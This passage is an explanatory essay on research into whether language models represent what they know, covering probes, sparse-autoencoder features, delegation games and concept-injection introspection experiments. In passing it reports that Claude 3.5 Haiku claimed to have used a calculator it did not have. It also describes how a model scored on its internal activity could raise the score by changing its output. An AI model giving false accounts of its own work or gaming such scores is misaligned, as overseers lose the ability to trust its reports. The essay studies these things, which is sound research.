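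K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The table gives three kinds of score for the Volvo question, all from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The last score comes from a probe that the researchers trained on other questions.

| Answer | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
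| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma usually answered "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Repeating the word "Volvo" from the question would also have been a good strategy here, but the probe did better than the other methods for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

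Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. By Dienes and Perner's standard, the word "knowledge" may be too strong, because Gemma answers the question without using the ranking that the probe finds. It makes some use of related information when it judges proposed answers, but it accepts "Volvo Buses", "BMW Group" and "BMW", each with more than 90% confidence, although they can't all be right.

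Even the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. A researcher could use the probe to choose the best answer from the list, but not to conclude that Gemma knows who makes the bus. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's activity favours the right answer, but not that Gemma has a state marking that answer as known.

### Recognising a name

Other researchers have found states that do control whether a model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

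Some features were active almost exclusively for known names, and others for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for "Yellow Submarine" and another for the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then changed these features while asking the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent basketball player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

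The "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the network attended to the name when looking up facts. The researchers found these features using the model as it was before chat training, which suggests that chat training put an existing signal to a new use. The rest of the network uses the features as indicators of whether the model can recall facts about a name, which is good evidence that this is their function. They are explicit representations in a stronger sense than information that only a probe can read.

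In 2025, Anthropic reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks it something. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model apologises instead. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

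These interventions had to be quite strong, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A more serious problem is that a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. These features had allowed the model to answer, since it declined when the researchers suppressed them enough.

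This state is even less specific than the feeling that a woman's name is on the tip of one's tongue, because that feeling is about a particular missing fact, while Haiku's features seem to respond partly to the person. These features would probably not prevent the mistake about the Volvo B58 either, since a model is likely to recognise both "Volvo" and "B58".

Ferrando and colleagues also asked models directly, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features shifted these answers only slightly, although it strongly affected whether the model declined to answer. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the model has a working marker for familiar names, but the marker has little effect on its answers to questions about what it knows.

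### Knowledge or difficulty?

A state that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might only represent how difficult the question is. Perner raised the same objection to experiments in which animals decline hard questions. One way to test this is to compare two models that know different things.

Kadavath and colleagues tested two models of 12 billion parameters, trained on different data. There were 650 trivia questions that only model A could answer and 826 that only model B could. The table gives each model's average prediction that it would be right.

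| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's prediction | 46% | 41% |
| B's prediction | 41% | 48% |

Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer itself. If the predictions depended only on difficulty, both models should have been more confident about the same group of questions. But the difference in confidence is only about six percentage points, so difficulty or something else the models share could still explain most of their success.

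In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with three newer models from different companies. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activity at the end of the question or another model's. Across all the questions, probes using the model's own activity did little or no better. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so one model's activity could also help predict whether another would answer correctly.

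On the questions where the models differed, all nine comparisons showed that a model's own activity better predicted whether it could answer factual questions, by about 5%, but it gave no advantage for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage arises because each model retrieves its own memories. Whether a model can name a bus manufacturer depends on what it has stored, so the question's difficulty can't fully predict whether the model will succeed.

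These probes detect some failures better than others. Chi and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's activity looks the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it retrieves a right one. A model that confidently retrieves "BMW" for the Volvo question may therefore have no internal sign of the mistake.

### Letting someone else answer

Probes also don't show whether a model uses the information. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this without relying on what models say about themselves, using methods adapted from experiments on animals. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or delegate it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt shows the model how well the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can tell what it knows should delegate the questions it would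 get wrong.

Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions and controlled for signs of difficulty such as topic, length and, for some questions, human ratings. For models that reveal their output probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

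Whether an answer was right is only a rough measure of confidence, because a confident model can be wrong. Ackerman also compared the models' choices with how widely they spread their probabilities over the possible answers. By this measure, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate was always right, so habits from training may have hidden part of their ability. Newer models tended to do better, and the newest in the study came out in August 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

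In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid that. This resembles the experiment in which people had to complete a word with anything except the word that had just flashed up. Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version, in which the prompt said that the earlier answer had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers modestly more often when told they had been wrong. For OpenAI's GPT models, none of the alternative explanations he tested could account for this effect.

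The Delegate Game makes it unlikely that models use only a general idea of which questions people find hard. But even if the signal depends on a model's own memory, it might represent "this is difficult" rather than "I don't know this".

### Where an answer came from

A model would have to distinguish among possible sources to represent why an answer is reliable. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model's predicted chance of being right changed when it was given new information. The prediction was 18% for a question about which US state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question. Hints also raised the predictions for mathematics problems, and correct hints raised them more than wrong ones.

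The prediction therefore depends on whether the model has a good source, but it is a single number, which could be 78% either because the answer is in an article or because the model learned it in training. If someone gave the model an article about the Volvo B58 and the number rose, that would not show that the model represented the article as the source.

Asking models for their reasons doesn't solve this, because their explanations can be false. In a study published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, as a person plausibly might, but it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in its activity and think it was guessing, though their method could have missed one.

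*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives better evidence that models distinguish sources. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a word such as "bread" and added it to a Claude model's activity while the model read an unrelated sentence. Lindsey calls this concept injection. The models could often name the injected word when asked what they were thinking about, and could still copy out the sentence correctly. All the models did much better than chance, so they kept some distinction between the text and activity that came from elsewhere. But the experiment used words rather than facts, and it didn't test whether a model can distinguish an answer it remembers from one it guesses.

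### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

If a model represents knowledge as its own, one might expect it to predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model and compared the two on new tasks.

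Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so one model being better at the task can't explain the results. More training examples hardly improved a model's predictions of the other model.

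The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on other tasks. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no evidence that 21 open models can access their own knowledge of language. They measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than to another, then asked it which sentence was better English. If a model can access its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting weights. The answers did not show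 this advantage, either for sentences or when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text.

Song and colleagues argue that Binder's team didn't control for how similar the models were. A model's answers will fit its own behaviour better than they fit a very different model's behaviour, even if it has no special access to itself.

Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude, without training it on any questions about the new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The old and new versions were closely related, so dissimilarity is a less convincing explanation here. The studies more likely conflict because Binder and colleagues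 trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song and colleagues tested models without such training.

Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that a model represents itself as the knower. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out what it would say and then read off the second letter. It can only use its own network for this, so it needs no state that distinguishes itself from other models. Similarly, the monitor that checks a single animal detector needs no state that distinguishes that detector from others.

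One of Ferrando's features seems to indicate that something is unknown, regardless of who lacks the knowledge. In a small Gemma chat model, it was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and separated them with a score of 0.73. It was also active for news reports about a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a man whose condition the authorities hadn't disclosed. If it were active for the Volvo question, it could indicate that the manufacturer is unknown without representing that the model is the one that doesn't know.

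Lindsey came closer to testing ownership. He inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in a conversation, as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as its own and treated it as intentional. Its claim about what it had meant to write therefore depended on both the conversation and its activity before the word appeared.

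The model could do this by checking whether the word fitted its earlier activity, just as the betting network compares an input with its copy. It would then represent a match or a mismatch, and report a match as "I meant that". The test also concerns an intention to write a word, not knowledge of a fact.

### Are the reports copied from people?

Language models are trained on many descriptions of what it is like to remember, doubt and think, so they can produce convincing reports of their own without examining their internal states. Ackerman avoids this problem by studying models' choices instead of their reports. Lindsey changes a model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too.

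In his main experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected word on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, since it could otherwise have noticed the word in its own reply. The injections didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so they hadn't simply biased it towards agreeing.

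In one failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The injection affected what the model wrote without making it report a thought about the ocean. Implicit knowledge in people likewise affects what they do without their reporting it.

Lindsey requires that a genuine report come from a representation of the state, such as "a thought about bread", and not directly from an urge to write "bread". He notes that some people call this representation a higher-order thought. He doesn't claim to have found such representations directly. The model's "yes" suggests that something in it registered the injection, but this could be as simple as a signal that its activity is unusual. When he injected random patterns with no known meaning at high strength, the model still reported a thought on 9 of 100 trials. A later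 paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), grades whether the model detects a thought separately from whether it identifies the thought.

Other researchers have adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people watch a measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reports that models can learn from examples in a prompt to monitor and control some of their own activity. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that the earlier experiments didn't rule out models succeeding without access to their own activity.

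*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) explains how a model that is scored on its internal activity while writing sentences could raise its score without any access to that activity. If cheerful sentences get high scores, the model can write more of them. To test whether a model can change how it processes a sentence, researchers can have a different model write the sentences. The paper reports only limited control.

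There is better evidence that language models monitor their own beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a model's internal state for a belief while leaving the text the same, and the model's reports about which belief was dominant changed as well. The change in the reports could not have come from the text.

Like a person, a model may have learned the words "I know" from people and still use them in response to its own internal state. But the strongest evidence linking models' reports to their internal states comes from experiments on injected words and competing beliefs, which a model could pass without distinguishing knowledge from a confident mistake. The closest test for knowledge itself is by Ferrando and colleagues, who changed the familiarity features and asked models whether they were sure they knew a name.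 The change had only a small effect, and even a large effect would not have shown whether a model that recognises the Volvo B58 represents that it knows who makes it.
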